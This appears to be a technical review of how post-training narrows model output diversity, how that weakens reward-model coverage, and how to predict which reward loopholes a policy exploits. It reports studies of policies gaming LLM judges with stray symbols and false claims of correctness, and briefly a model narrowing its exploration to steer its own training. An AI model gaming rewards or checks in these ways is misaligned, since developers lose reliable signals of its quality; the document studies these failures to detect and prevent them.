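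The type of reward may also affect how much diversity training removes. On average, the variant rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while one of the two variants rewarded for working code kept 88%. But much of that gap comes from a single code-reasoning task, on which the instruction-following variant's diversity doubled. The other code variant, which did well on HumanEval, also kept more than 88%.

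The answers mainly lost diversity in meaning. Averaged over the tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to 1.8. In story writing, the final Think model's distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On GSM8K both measures fell. On PRISM, a set of questions about contested topics that people reasonably answer differently, the Think model lost 78% of its semantic diversity.

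### Is the loss in the weights or in the format?

A Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format might itself reduce the diversity of its answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. They report that diversity did not recover, and conclude that the loss is in the model's weights.

Their measurements support this on most tasks. On GSM8K, mean embedding distance stayed at 0.05. On HumanEval it fell from 0.12 to 0.06, further from the base model's 0.41. Summarisation is an exception, though:

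| Source of the texts to summarise | Base | Think | Think, reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| News (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Suppressing the reasoning roughly doubled diversity on all three datasets and restored nearly all of the lost diversity on the Reddit posts, but quality fell. On CNN/DailyMail, a judge model chose the Think model's summary over a reference summary 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Some of the extra diversity probably came from bad summaries, but the study did not separate good summaries from bad ones, so its general conclusion is too strong for this kind of task.

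Even where suppressing the reasoning doesn't change diversity, the model may still be able to give the missing answers. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity by asking the model for several answers with their probabilities. A loss "in the weights" may therefore simply mean that the model no longer gives certain answers by default.

Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of each of six value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. At checkpoints throughout training, they tested which side the models took by default and, separately, whether they could take the other side when told to. After supervised fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. DPO and reinforcement learning also shifted the default towards the trained side. At first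 the models could still take the opposing side when told to, but this ability declined as training continued. In most cases where a model failed to do so, it also could not recognise which answer matched the view it had been told to take.

These experiments provide controlled evidence that data can narrow a policy under any of the three methods, but they used deliberately one-sided data, so the results are not a forecast for an ordinary training run. They also suggest that when a kind of answer disappears from ordinary samples, a developer can test whether the model can still produce it by asking for it explicitly. If the model complies, only its default has changed. If it fails, training may have damaged the ability or taught the model to refuse. The developer can check for refusal by asking the model to pick the matching answer from a list.

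### Fewer errors, or fewer ways of being right

Training removes some diversity by removing mistakes, which is desirable. Wrong answers often differ from one another, so a model that stops making them will look less diverse even if its correct answers are as varied as before. On tasks where a program could check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity over all 16 outputs and over the correct outputs alone. The fall in diversity among correct outputs, divided by the fall among all outputs, estimates how much of the loss is real narrowing rather than the removal of mistakes.

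On GSM8K, mean embedding distance over all outputs fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct outputs it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the lost diversity is therefore real narrowing among correct outputs, and the rest comes from the removal of errors.

The researchers' own estimates of the narrowing share vary widely between tasks:

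- 83% on IFEval, where the model must follow checkable instructions about format
- 57–64% on maths
- 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems
- under 10% on HumanEval, where most of the base model's programs failed

The exact percentages are uncertain, because the published averages for the final Think model imply a share of about 65% on MBPP rather than the reported 38%. IFEval still has the highest share and HumanEval the lowest, so the contrast between them is more reliable than any single percentage.

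The two averages may also cover different problems. This calculation needs at least two correct outputs for a problem, and a weak model reaches that number on fewer and probably easier problems than a strong one. Restricting the comparison to problems that both models solve at least twice would remove this selection bias, but it would also exclude the hardest problems.

Losing diversity among correct answers has practical consequences even when accuracy is high. A common way to improve reliability is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one, which works best when the samples make different mistakes. Agreement among samples from a collapsed policy is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed were both right about 49% of the time, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were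 about twice as diverse. Voting over 16 samples raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by seven.

### When fine-tuning leaves too much diversity

The Olmo 3 study compares diversity with that of the base model, which may not have the right amount itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) instead compares a model with the target distribution it is supposed to learn. The collision probability, C, is the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same, and the collision ratio, R, is the model's C divided by the target's. The model repeats itself too much if R is above 1 and is too varied, or over-dispersed, if R is below 1.

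Suppose 90% of people answer yes to a survey question and 10% answer no. Two random people agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A model that answers yes half the time agrees with itself with probability 0.5, so R, the ratio of the model's probability to the human one, is about 0.61. Such over-dispersion can also matter for safety. If a model should always refuse a request but complies one time in ten, R is 0.82, and the extra diversity comes from its failures to refuse.

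Skobelev and colleagues show that limited training data can push R in either direction. For a model that chooses among tokens, the average ratio over repeated training runs is

E[R] = 1 + (variance + squared bias + 2p·b) / C(p)

where p is the target distribution and b is the model's average error in each probability. Variation between runs and squared bias always increase repetition. The last term can be negative, as it is when the model gives too little probability to the target's favourite answers. In the survey example there is no variance, squared bias adds 0.32, and the last term subtracts 0.64. The result is 1 − 0.32/0.82, or 0.61 again.

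They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the gap to 0.1. A model that learns its target distribution well must therefore be about as diverse as that distribution.

The experiments fit the theory. The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, on human answers to three large surveys. Three began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four ended near 1 on every survey once they had enough data. On human solutions to programming problems, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 whether they started above or below it.

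This is compatible with what happened to Olmo 3. If fine-tuning tends to reproduce the diversity of its data, data from two similar teachers should produce a narrow model, and the Think model may have matched its target quite well. The experiments do not cover preference training or reinforcement learning, where a reward defines the target instead of a sample of answers.

Collapse is easy to recognise on prompts where the target distribution is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a uniformly random choice, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts the gap in log-probability exceeded 14, which makes one option over a million times as likely as another. Doubling the temperature would still leave a ratio of about 1,100 to 1. The paper traces the problem to instruction-focused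 post-training, so a few prompts with known target distributions would be a useful and easy addition to the test set.

### A procedure for finding the cause

The developer should run the same sampling protocol on the first and last checkpoint of every stage and on several in between, with extra checkpoints near the start, where Dierking and colleagues found that the default shifted fastest. The baseline for each stage should be the checkpoint it started from. If the base model were the baseline, the Instruct fine-tuning of Olmo 3 would look like a cause of collapse, when it partly reversed an earlier one.

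When diversity falls sharply at a training stage, the next step is to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. The comparison should use problems that both checkpoints can solve and the same number of correct answers from each. If diversity fell overall but not among correct answers, training removed errors and there may be nothing to repair. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so a minimum quality score from a judge must replace it. For requests the model should refuse, the useful split is between refusals and all other responses.

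If the correct answers did narrow, the developer should examine the data before blaming the algorithm. What to look for depends on the stage:

1. For supervised fine-tuning, measure the diversity of each data source separately. Most datasets contain one answer per prompt, so this may require going back to each teacher model for 16 answers to a sample of prompts. A fine-tuned model about as diverse as its sources has learned what they contain, and broader sources are the obvious remedy.
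2. For preference data, take pairs that raters judged equally correct and check whether they preferred the answer that the base model finds more probable. A strong tendency suggests typicality bias.
3. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, collect answers that people consider equally good and divide the typical reward gap between them by β. A result of 2 means the optimum multiplies their ratio by 7.4, and a result of 10 means it multiplies it by 22,000.

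A model might also narrow its own exploration to influence what it learns in training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility.

These checks can identify a likely cause but cannot prove it, because training stages usually differ in data, algorithm and starting point. To test the cause, the developer can run short training experiments from one checkpoint, changing a single factor each time, such as the number of teachers or the value of β. If broader data preserve diversity under the same algorithm, the developer has good reason to change the data first.

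## Checking what the reward model has seen

Reward model coverage is how well the answers used to train a reward model represent those it will later score. Developers usually train the reward model on comparisons between answers from their own policy. If that policy has already lost diversity, reinforcement learning may later lead it to produce answers unlike any in the comparisons.

A narrow policy can weaken the reward model, both because comparisons between similar answers carry little information and because some kinds of answer may hardly appear in the comparisons.

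### The information in one comparison

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score r. The probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only determine the differences between scores.

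Suppose the score depends on one feature of the answer, such as politeness, multiplied by an unknown weight w. If two answers differ by d on that feature, the rater prefers the first with probability p = σ(wd). The log-likelihood of the rater's choice is ln p if they pick the first answer and ln(1 − p) if they pick the second. Differentiating with respect to w shows how strongly each choice pushes the estimate of w: by (1 − p)d in one case and by −pd in the other. At the true weight these pushes average to zero. Their variance is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity:

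I = p · (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) · p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so the information is at most d²/4, which approaches zero as the two answers become more alike. The table gives values for a true weight of 1.

| Difference d | Raters who prefer the better answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.0045 |

About 80 comparisons at d = 0.1 would provide as much information as one at d = 1. Comparisons between extremely different answers are also uninformative, because everyone makes the same choice.

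Real reward models use thousands of features, so d becomes a list of differences and the information becomes a matrix, p(1 − p)ddᵀ (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The matrix's entries are zero for any feature on which the two answers agree. If a collapsed policy is always equally polite, comparing its answers will never show how much raters value politeness. The reward model will still score a rude answer that turns up later, using a weight on politeness that was never tested against raters' labels.

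Raters also make more mistakes when answers are close in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculated the effect for pairs of answers whose quality follows a normal distribution. In one of their examples, about 67% of labels match the true order, rising to 84% when the spread in quality is roughly three times as large.

### The coverage coefficient

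Let μ(y|x) be the distribution that produced the training answers and π(y|x) the policy that the reward model later has to score. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

C = max π(y|x)/μ(y|x)

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to analyse preference training. The ratio is 1 if the two distributions are identical and infinite if the later policy can give an answer that the earlier one could not.

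The coefficient limits how much the reward model's average error can grow. If e(y) is the size of its error on answer y, then for one prompt

Σ π(y)e(y) = Σ [π(y)/μ(y)] · μ(y)e(y) ≤ C · Σ μ(y)e(y)

The average error on the later policy's answers is therefore at most C times the average error on the training answers.

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average training error is 0.001. Answers with invented citations make up 0.1% of the training answers and 20% of the later policy's outputs, while all other answers keep their relative shares. Now suppose the policy had collapsed before anyone collected the comparisons, so that answers with invented citations made up only 0.001% of the training answers, with the same average training error.

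| Share in training | Share in later policy | Coverage coefficient | Bound on later error | Examples per 100,000 training answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 200 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 20% | 20,000 | 20 | 1 |

An error cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so a bound of 20 is meaningless. The larger bound doesn't mean that the reward model is a hundred times worse after the collapse. If it were completely wrong about invented citations and right about everything else, its average error on the later policy would be 0.2 in both rows. This failure would add 0.001 to the training error in the first row, enough to account for all of it, but only 0.00001 in the second, too little to notice.

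The maximum ratio is a pessimistic choice, because one answer can determine it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) instead uses the square root of Σ π²/μ, which is about 6.4 before the collapse and 63 after it. Tang and colleagues multiply this coefficient by the square root of the mean squared training error. A mean squared error of 0.001 therefore gives a bound of 0.2 before the collapse and 2 after it, and the second is still meaningless. They also separate changes in answers from changes in prompts, since a reward model can receive unfamiliar text because users have started asking about something new.

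Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a sufficiently low test error does guarantee a good policy. In the example, though, how low the error must be depends heavily on coverage. To guarantee a later error of at most 0.02, the training error must be below 0.0001 with a coefficient of 200, and below 0.000001 with a coefficient of 20,000.

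### Why a narrow policy may do less harm than this

The example assumes that invented citations reach 20% of outputs however rare they were initially, which is doubtful. At the optimum of KL-regularised training, a given reward advantage multiplies the odds of an invented citation by the same factor whatever the starting rate. An advantage that raises the rate from 0.1% to 20% would therefore raise a starting rate of 0.001% to only about 0.25%. The coefficient would then be about 250, not 20,000, and the reward model would rarely score the kinds of answers least represented in its training data.

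In a related argument, Song and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs good coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting policy. DPO needs coverage of every possible policy, because it penalises drift only on answers in its dataset.

However, limiting KL divergence only weakly limits the coverage coefficient. Raising the rate of invented citations from 0.1% to 20% requires a divergence of only 0.88 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms), and raising it from 0.001% to 20% requires 1.80. The models that Song and colleagues trained to summarise Reddit posts ended up 27 to 69 nats from their starting policies. Much of that divergence probably came from changes in wording, but a small fraction of it would be enough to make a rare kind of answer common. Song and colleagues also warn that the ratio can grow exponentially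 with the divergence.

The argument from the KL penalty also assumes that reinforcement learning starts from the policy that supplied the comparisons. Developers may instead reuse an old reward model with a new policy, or broaden the policy after collecting the labels. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues showed that learned reward models can fail when reused to train new policies from scratch, although they studied simple control tasks, not language models.

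A stronger defence is to collect new comparisons from the current policy. If 20% of its answers contain invented citations, 32% of randomly chosen pairs will have one answer with them and one without, compared with only 0.2% of pairs in the original training data. A few hundred new labels could therefore correct how the reward model scores invented citations.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for DPO. Each round of labels moves the policy closer to the target, so the next round has better coverage, even without deliberate exploration. In the paper's worst case, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many comparisons if the responses come from the original policy, but only a fixed number of extra comparisons if they come from the updated policies. The proof assumes that the policies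 belong to a simple class and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but fresh labels also worked better in the paper's experiments on language models.

Their result requires each batch to exceed a minimum size. That minimum grows as coverage gets worse, so a collapsed starting policy requires larger batches at the start. They also propose choosing some comparisons by design to cover the important features, so that this coverage doesn't depend on what the starting policy produces.

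Another difficulty is that the policy producing the responses to be labeled may be growing less varied. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the entropy of responses fell continuously during training. New labels cover the policy's current responses but may not cover those it produces after the next round.

### Experiments with a fixed number of comparisons

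There is little direct evidence that diversity collapse damages reward models. A good test would collapse one policy to several different degrees and train a reward model on the same number of comparisons from each version. The closest experiments instead vary something related to diversity.

Sun and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and ranked them with a "golden" reward model in place of people. In one condition they paired the two middle-ranked answers, and in the other they paired the best with the worst. Both conditions used 40,000 noisy labels. They then trained reward models, used each one to choose the best of 500 new answers, and measured how good the chosen answers really were.

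With the similar pairs, the reward models often failed to improve on the original policy. Comparing answers to different prompts improved the results substantially, presumably because those answers differed more in quality. This was much less necessary with the best-and-worst pairs. Randomly chosen pairs had about the same average quality gap as the similar pairs, so ordinary data collection may have the same problem.

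This is good evidence that pairs of similar quality make poor training data, but it doesn't show the same for pairs of similar meaning. Ten very different metaphors could be equally good, and two nearly identical answers could differ greatly in quality. Running the best-and-worst condition also requires already having a good reward model.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on answers from one of the four, UltraFeedback. For every two candidate reward functions, they also divided disagreement on the training comparisons by disagreement on the test answers, and they called the lowest such ratio connectivity. If connectivity is near zero, two reward functions can agree almost completely on the training comparisons and still rank the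 test answers differently, as in the example of the policy that was always equally polite.

| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, even though their score gaps were larger than SHP's. They concentrate on safety, whereas the test set covers general requests, so the result is better evidence of harm from training on the wrong topics than of harm from a collapsed policy. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but accuracy could also be poor when connectivity was high.

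Current reward models also often fail to identify which style of answer a prompt calls for. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four answers to each request in different styles, then wrote prompts that each called for one of the four. The best of 24 reward models preferred the appropriate answer in 70% of pairs and ranked it first of four only 49% of the time. The benchmark does not examine the models' training data, so narrow coverage in that data is only one possible explanation.

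### Overoptimisation in repeated rounds

Reward model overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but makes the answers worse by the standard the score is supposed to represent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual way to study it. Researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, train a smaller reward model on its preferences, and optimise a policy against the smaller one. They can score every answer with both models, so they can see when the scores diverge. More training data and larger reward models reduce the problem.

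Another remedy is to collect comparisons from the latest policy, retrain the reward model and optimise again. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, proposed repeating this indefinitely because its reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had little data. Its safety comparisons, for example, contained few really good responses to harmful requests, because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers to continue the conversation. Some of the resulting policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

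The researchers worried that reinforcement learning would reduce the variety of new data, so they collected answers from several checkpoints at once. They then trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the original sources and another on an equally large mixture, with a third from the original sources, a third from answers selected by a reward model and a third from the newly trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This supports mixing sources, but the new answers were also better, so greater variety may not explain the gain.

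In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold reward model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances, however they combined the data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

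Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, but it also gave the reward model more data. Comparing datasets of equal size is a fairer test of variety, and in that test a sample from all the rounds did only slightly better than the latest round alone. The number of comparisons evidently mattered more than the number of policies they came from.

The choice of starting policy had a larger effect. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to falling entropy. That is plausible, but the policy also kept flaws from earlier overoptimisation, and the experiment did not separate the two causes.

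A reward can also remain accurate on answers unlike those used to prepare it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a language model judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers checked the judge against an answer key on all 25,600 samples from a training run. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. This was a short run of a small model on questions with known answers, and automated judges can have loopholes. Still, it shows that a reward can stay reliable as the policy changes, so developers have to measure whether theirs has.

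### The coverage audit

An audit looks for kinds of answer that the current policy gives often but that are rare in the reward model's training data. It needs the original comparisons, the checkpoints that supplied them and the current policy.

1. **Sample the old and new policies.** Use the same prompts and the same sampling settings for both, and add some recent user prompts to catch changes in what people ask. The old policy's samples show why a kind of answer is missing from the labels. Either the policy never gave it, or someone filtered it out.
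2. **Cluster the outputs.** Put the training answers and the new samples into one pool before clustering, so that the groups are comparable. Embeddings tend to group answers by topic, so it helps to subtract the average embedding for each prompt first. People should read a few answers from each cluster and name what they have in common.
3. **Count the labels in each cluster.** Divide the cluster's share of the current policy's outputs by its share of the training answers to estimate the coverage ratio. Also count how many comparisons set an answer from this cluster against one from another. A hundred comparisons within a cluster may reveal almost nothing about whether people like that kind of answer.
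4. **Have people re-score the sparse clusters.** Raters compare answers from each sparse cluster with answers to the same prompts from well-covered clusters, without seeing the reward model's scores. They should do the same for pairs of well-covered clusters, to provide a baseline.

With 20,000 training comparisons, or 40,000 answers, the earlier example might produce these counts:

| Cluster | Training answers | Share of training | Share of current policy | Ratio |
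|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real citations | 23,960 | 59.9% | 50% | 0.8 |
| No citations | 16,000 | 40% | 30% | 0.8 |
| Invented citations | 40 | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |

If the old policy had collapsed to 0.001%, the last cluster would probably contain no training answers. The estimated ratio would then be infinite, so the number of labels is more useful to report than the ratio alone.

The re-scoring should test the reward model's preferences, not its raw scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model trained on comparisons does not measure quality on an absolute scale. With 200 comparisons per cluster, the margin of error on the reward model's agreement with people is about seven percentage points. Agreement can be lower even where coverage is good, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The direction of the errors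 matters more than the agreement rate. If people prefer the answer with invented citations 20% of the time and the reward model prefers it 70% of the time, further training will probably make such answers more common.

Humans don't need to re-score answers that a program can check, since developers can compare the reward with the true result on every training sample. For requests that the model should refuse, ordinary samples may contain too few harmful answers to audit, so developers can add varied unsafe outputs from red-teaming.

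Clustering can hide a gap when answers differ in a small but important way, such as a changed dose, so raters should also check some high-scoring answers from the well-covered clusters. The audit covers only what the current policy produces, so developers need to repeat it after each round of training.

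## Predicting which reward loopholes a policy will find

A coverage audit may show that a reward model wrongly prefers some kind of answer, but not whether training will make that answer common. The same uncertainty applies to test suites and language model judges, which can accept wrong answers that no policy ever learns to give. Training reinforces a loophole only if the policy produces answers that exploit it and the reward accepts them. The first condition depends on the policy's distribution of outputs, so a loss of diversity can change which loopholes the policy finds.

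### Exposure

Suppose a training step draws N responses. If the policy's propensity for a loophole is p and the reward accepts it with probability f, its false-positive rate, then the expected number of rewarded samples per step is

exposure = N · p · f

In a step with 256 responses, a loophole that makes up 3% of them and is rewarded 40% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that makes up 1% and is rewarded 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. By this measure, the policy should find the first loophole sooner, because it collects rewards there faster. Someone who tested only the reward would rank them the other way round.

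Narrowing the policy can raise or lower a loophole's exposure. If fine-tuning made the second loophole a hundred times rarer, its exposure would fall to 0.023, or about seven rewarded samples in a run of 300 steps. If fine-tuning concentrated the policy on that loophole and raised its propensity to 10%, its exposure would rise to 23. Token entropy and the Vendi score could fall in both cases, so neither can replace a count of the samples that use the loophole.

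*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward hacking is worse when the starting policy is narrower. The evidence is weak because the paper compares only three starting policies, all with token entropies between 0.81 and 0.82.

### What one reward is worth

Exposure counts rewards, but some rewards change the policy more than others. In GRPO, the size of the update depends on how the other answers to the same prompt did. Suppose the reward gives 1 or 0 and accepts a share q of a group of eight answers. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), so the score of an accepted answer, called its advantage, is

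(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

(Some software divides by eight instead of seven when it calculates the variance, which makes the advantages about 7% larger.)

| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | none rejected |

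The policy learns nothing from a group of eight answers that all get the same reward, even if all eight are exploits. An answer gets the largest advantage when it is the only one accepted in its group, seven times what it would get if seven of the eight were accepted. If the policy can't solve the prompt, that one accepted answer may well be an exploit.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest prompts. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but this wouldn't remove the problem, since the two advantages would be 0.875 and 0.125, which still differ by a factor of seven.

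The same arithmetic shows when a loophole gains ground on average. The reward accepts it with probability f, for an advantage proportional to 1 − q, and rejects it otherwise, for an advantage proportional to −q. The average is proportional to

f(1 − q) − (1 − f)q = f − q

A loophole therefore tends to grow only if the reward accepts it more often than it accepts the group's answers in general. This can reverse a ranking by exposure. If the reward accepts 22% of all answers (q = 0.22), multiplying each propensity by f − q gives 0.0054 for the loophole accepted 40% of the time and 0.0068 for the one accepted 90% of the time, so the second should grow faster. The two rankings agree only when q is below 15%.

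### Predicting the first loophole

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether exposure measured before training predicts which loophole a policy will exploit first. The policy, a small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered maths problems. Its only reward came from a language model judge that compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers studied 14 kinds of response known to fool such judges, including stray symbols, empty opening phrases and unsupported claims to be correct.

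By itself, the policy produced these 14 patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses. With 256 responses per step, their combined exposure would have been under 0.03 even if a judge accepted all of them, so Lyu and colleagues raised the propensities on purpose. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. They split the patterns into three groups, gave each pattern a share of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and rotated the shares over three starting policies so that every pattern received every share once. Because the shares did not depend on what the judges accepted, the researchers could separate the effect of propensity from that of the false-positive rate.

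Before training, they measured propensity by drawing 4,000 samples from each starting policy for each set of problems, and they tried every pattern on every judge with 471 problems. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with eight answers to each of 32 prompts per step and no KL penalty. Every ten steps, they drew 200 answers and measured the share that followed one pattern, were wrong, and fooled the judge. They counted a loophole as exploited once this share had risen by five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

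The 36 main runs used seven judges:

- 24 runs combined four judges with hard and easy problems and the three starting policies.
- Nine runs tried three further judges on the hard problems.
- Three control runs used policies fine-tuned without any of the patterns.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, none of them controls. The table compares exposure with its two factors. The last column gives the chance that an exploited pattern would score higher than an unexploited one, and covers only the 24 runs with the original four judges.

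| Predictor | First loophole named correctly | Exploited pattern ranked above unexploited |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 97.4% |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

The false-positive rate is good for distinguishing dangerous patterns from harmless ones, but poor for predicting which one a policy will exploit first. In five runs, the policy first exploited a pattern that had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

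A judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation even less well. One judge, fine-tuned from another, was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three hard-problem runs and exploited the original judge in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted stray symbols on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The exploited patterns had earned a few hundred rewards by then, so doubling the exposure halved the waiting time. The fitted curve puts the start of exploitation at about step 89 for an exposure of 3.1 and step 119 for 2.3. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

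### Rival loopholes and patches

Replacing a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with exploits is far from ordinary practice. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues replaced only 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They used two patterns per run, chosen so that exposure and one of its factors gave different predictions. They recorded the predictions before training, and in all six runs the predictions from exposure were correct about which loophole would come first.

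| First loophole: propensity, false-positive rate, exposure | Rival: propensity, false-positive rate, exposure | First exploited | Rival exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1%, 61%, 3.33 | 0.6%, 90%, 1.35 | step 60 | never |
| 2.2%, 61%, 3.37 | 0.4%, 90%, 0.89 | step 50 | step 70 |
| 2.5%, 69%, 4.33 | 0.7%, 86%, 1.46 | step 40 | step 50 |
| 2.6%, 69%, 4.55 | 0.6%, 86%, 1.24 | step 40 | step 170 |
| 1.4%, 90%, 3.23 | 1.9%, 30%, 1.43 | step 60 | never |
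| 1.6%, 90%, 3.66 | 2.0%, 30%, 1.55 | step 50 | never |

In three of the first four runs, the rival had replaced the first loophole by step 300. The f − q rule explains why. Once most of a group uses the first loophole, q approaches that loophole's own false-positive rate, perhaps 61%. A rival that passes 90% of the time can then become more common if the policy still produces it. In the first run, the policy had stopped producing the rival by then, so the first loophole remained dominant. Exposure at the start therefore predicts which loophole dominates first, but not necessarily which one dominates by the end of training.

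Four more runs simulated a patch by adding a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which loophole the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. Patching the previously dominant loophole delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, after which the policy exploited another. In the run where exposure was wrong, the judge accepted 26% of all answers and the predicted pattern had a false-positive rate of 30%, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never became more common.

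### Hard prompts and easy ones

In the main runs, policies exploited judges only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. By the formula for groups of eight, an accepted exploit was therefore worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems. Most patterns on the easy problems also passed less often than the average answer, so they tended to become rarer. When Lyu and colleagues replaced exposure with a score based on f − q, they separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better (99.3%). But the hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole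 gap.

The results are impressive for such a simple formula, but they come from one small model, 14 patterns that the researchers already knew about, and runs of 300 steps. The 12 exploited main runs also share just three starting policies. In the six runs with two patterns, exposure and the f − q score always agreed, so these runs can't show which is right when the two conflict.

### False positives that did not spread

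High exposure does not guarantee that exploitation will grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems, using the roughly three tests that come with each problem as the reward. For comparison, a second set of runs used about a hundred generated tests per problem. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and noted which passed the original tests but failed the generated ones.

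This check takes little compute, and it predicted well which problems would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the programs were wrong, and most of the rest reflected quirks of the tests. But their share did not grow over 400 training steps, and on new problems the model trained with the original tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind the other model.

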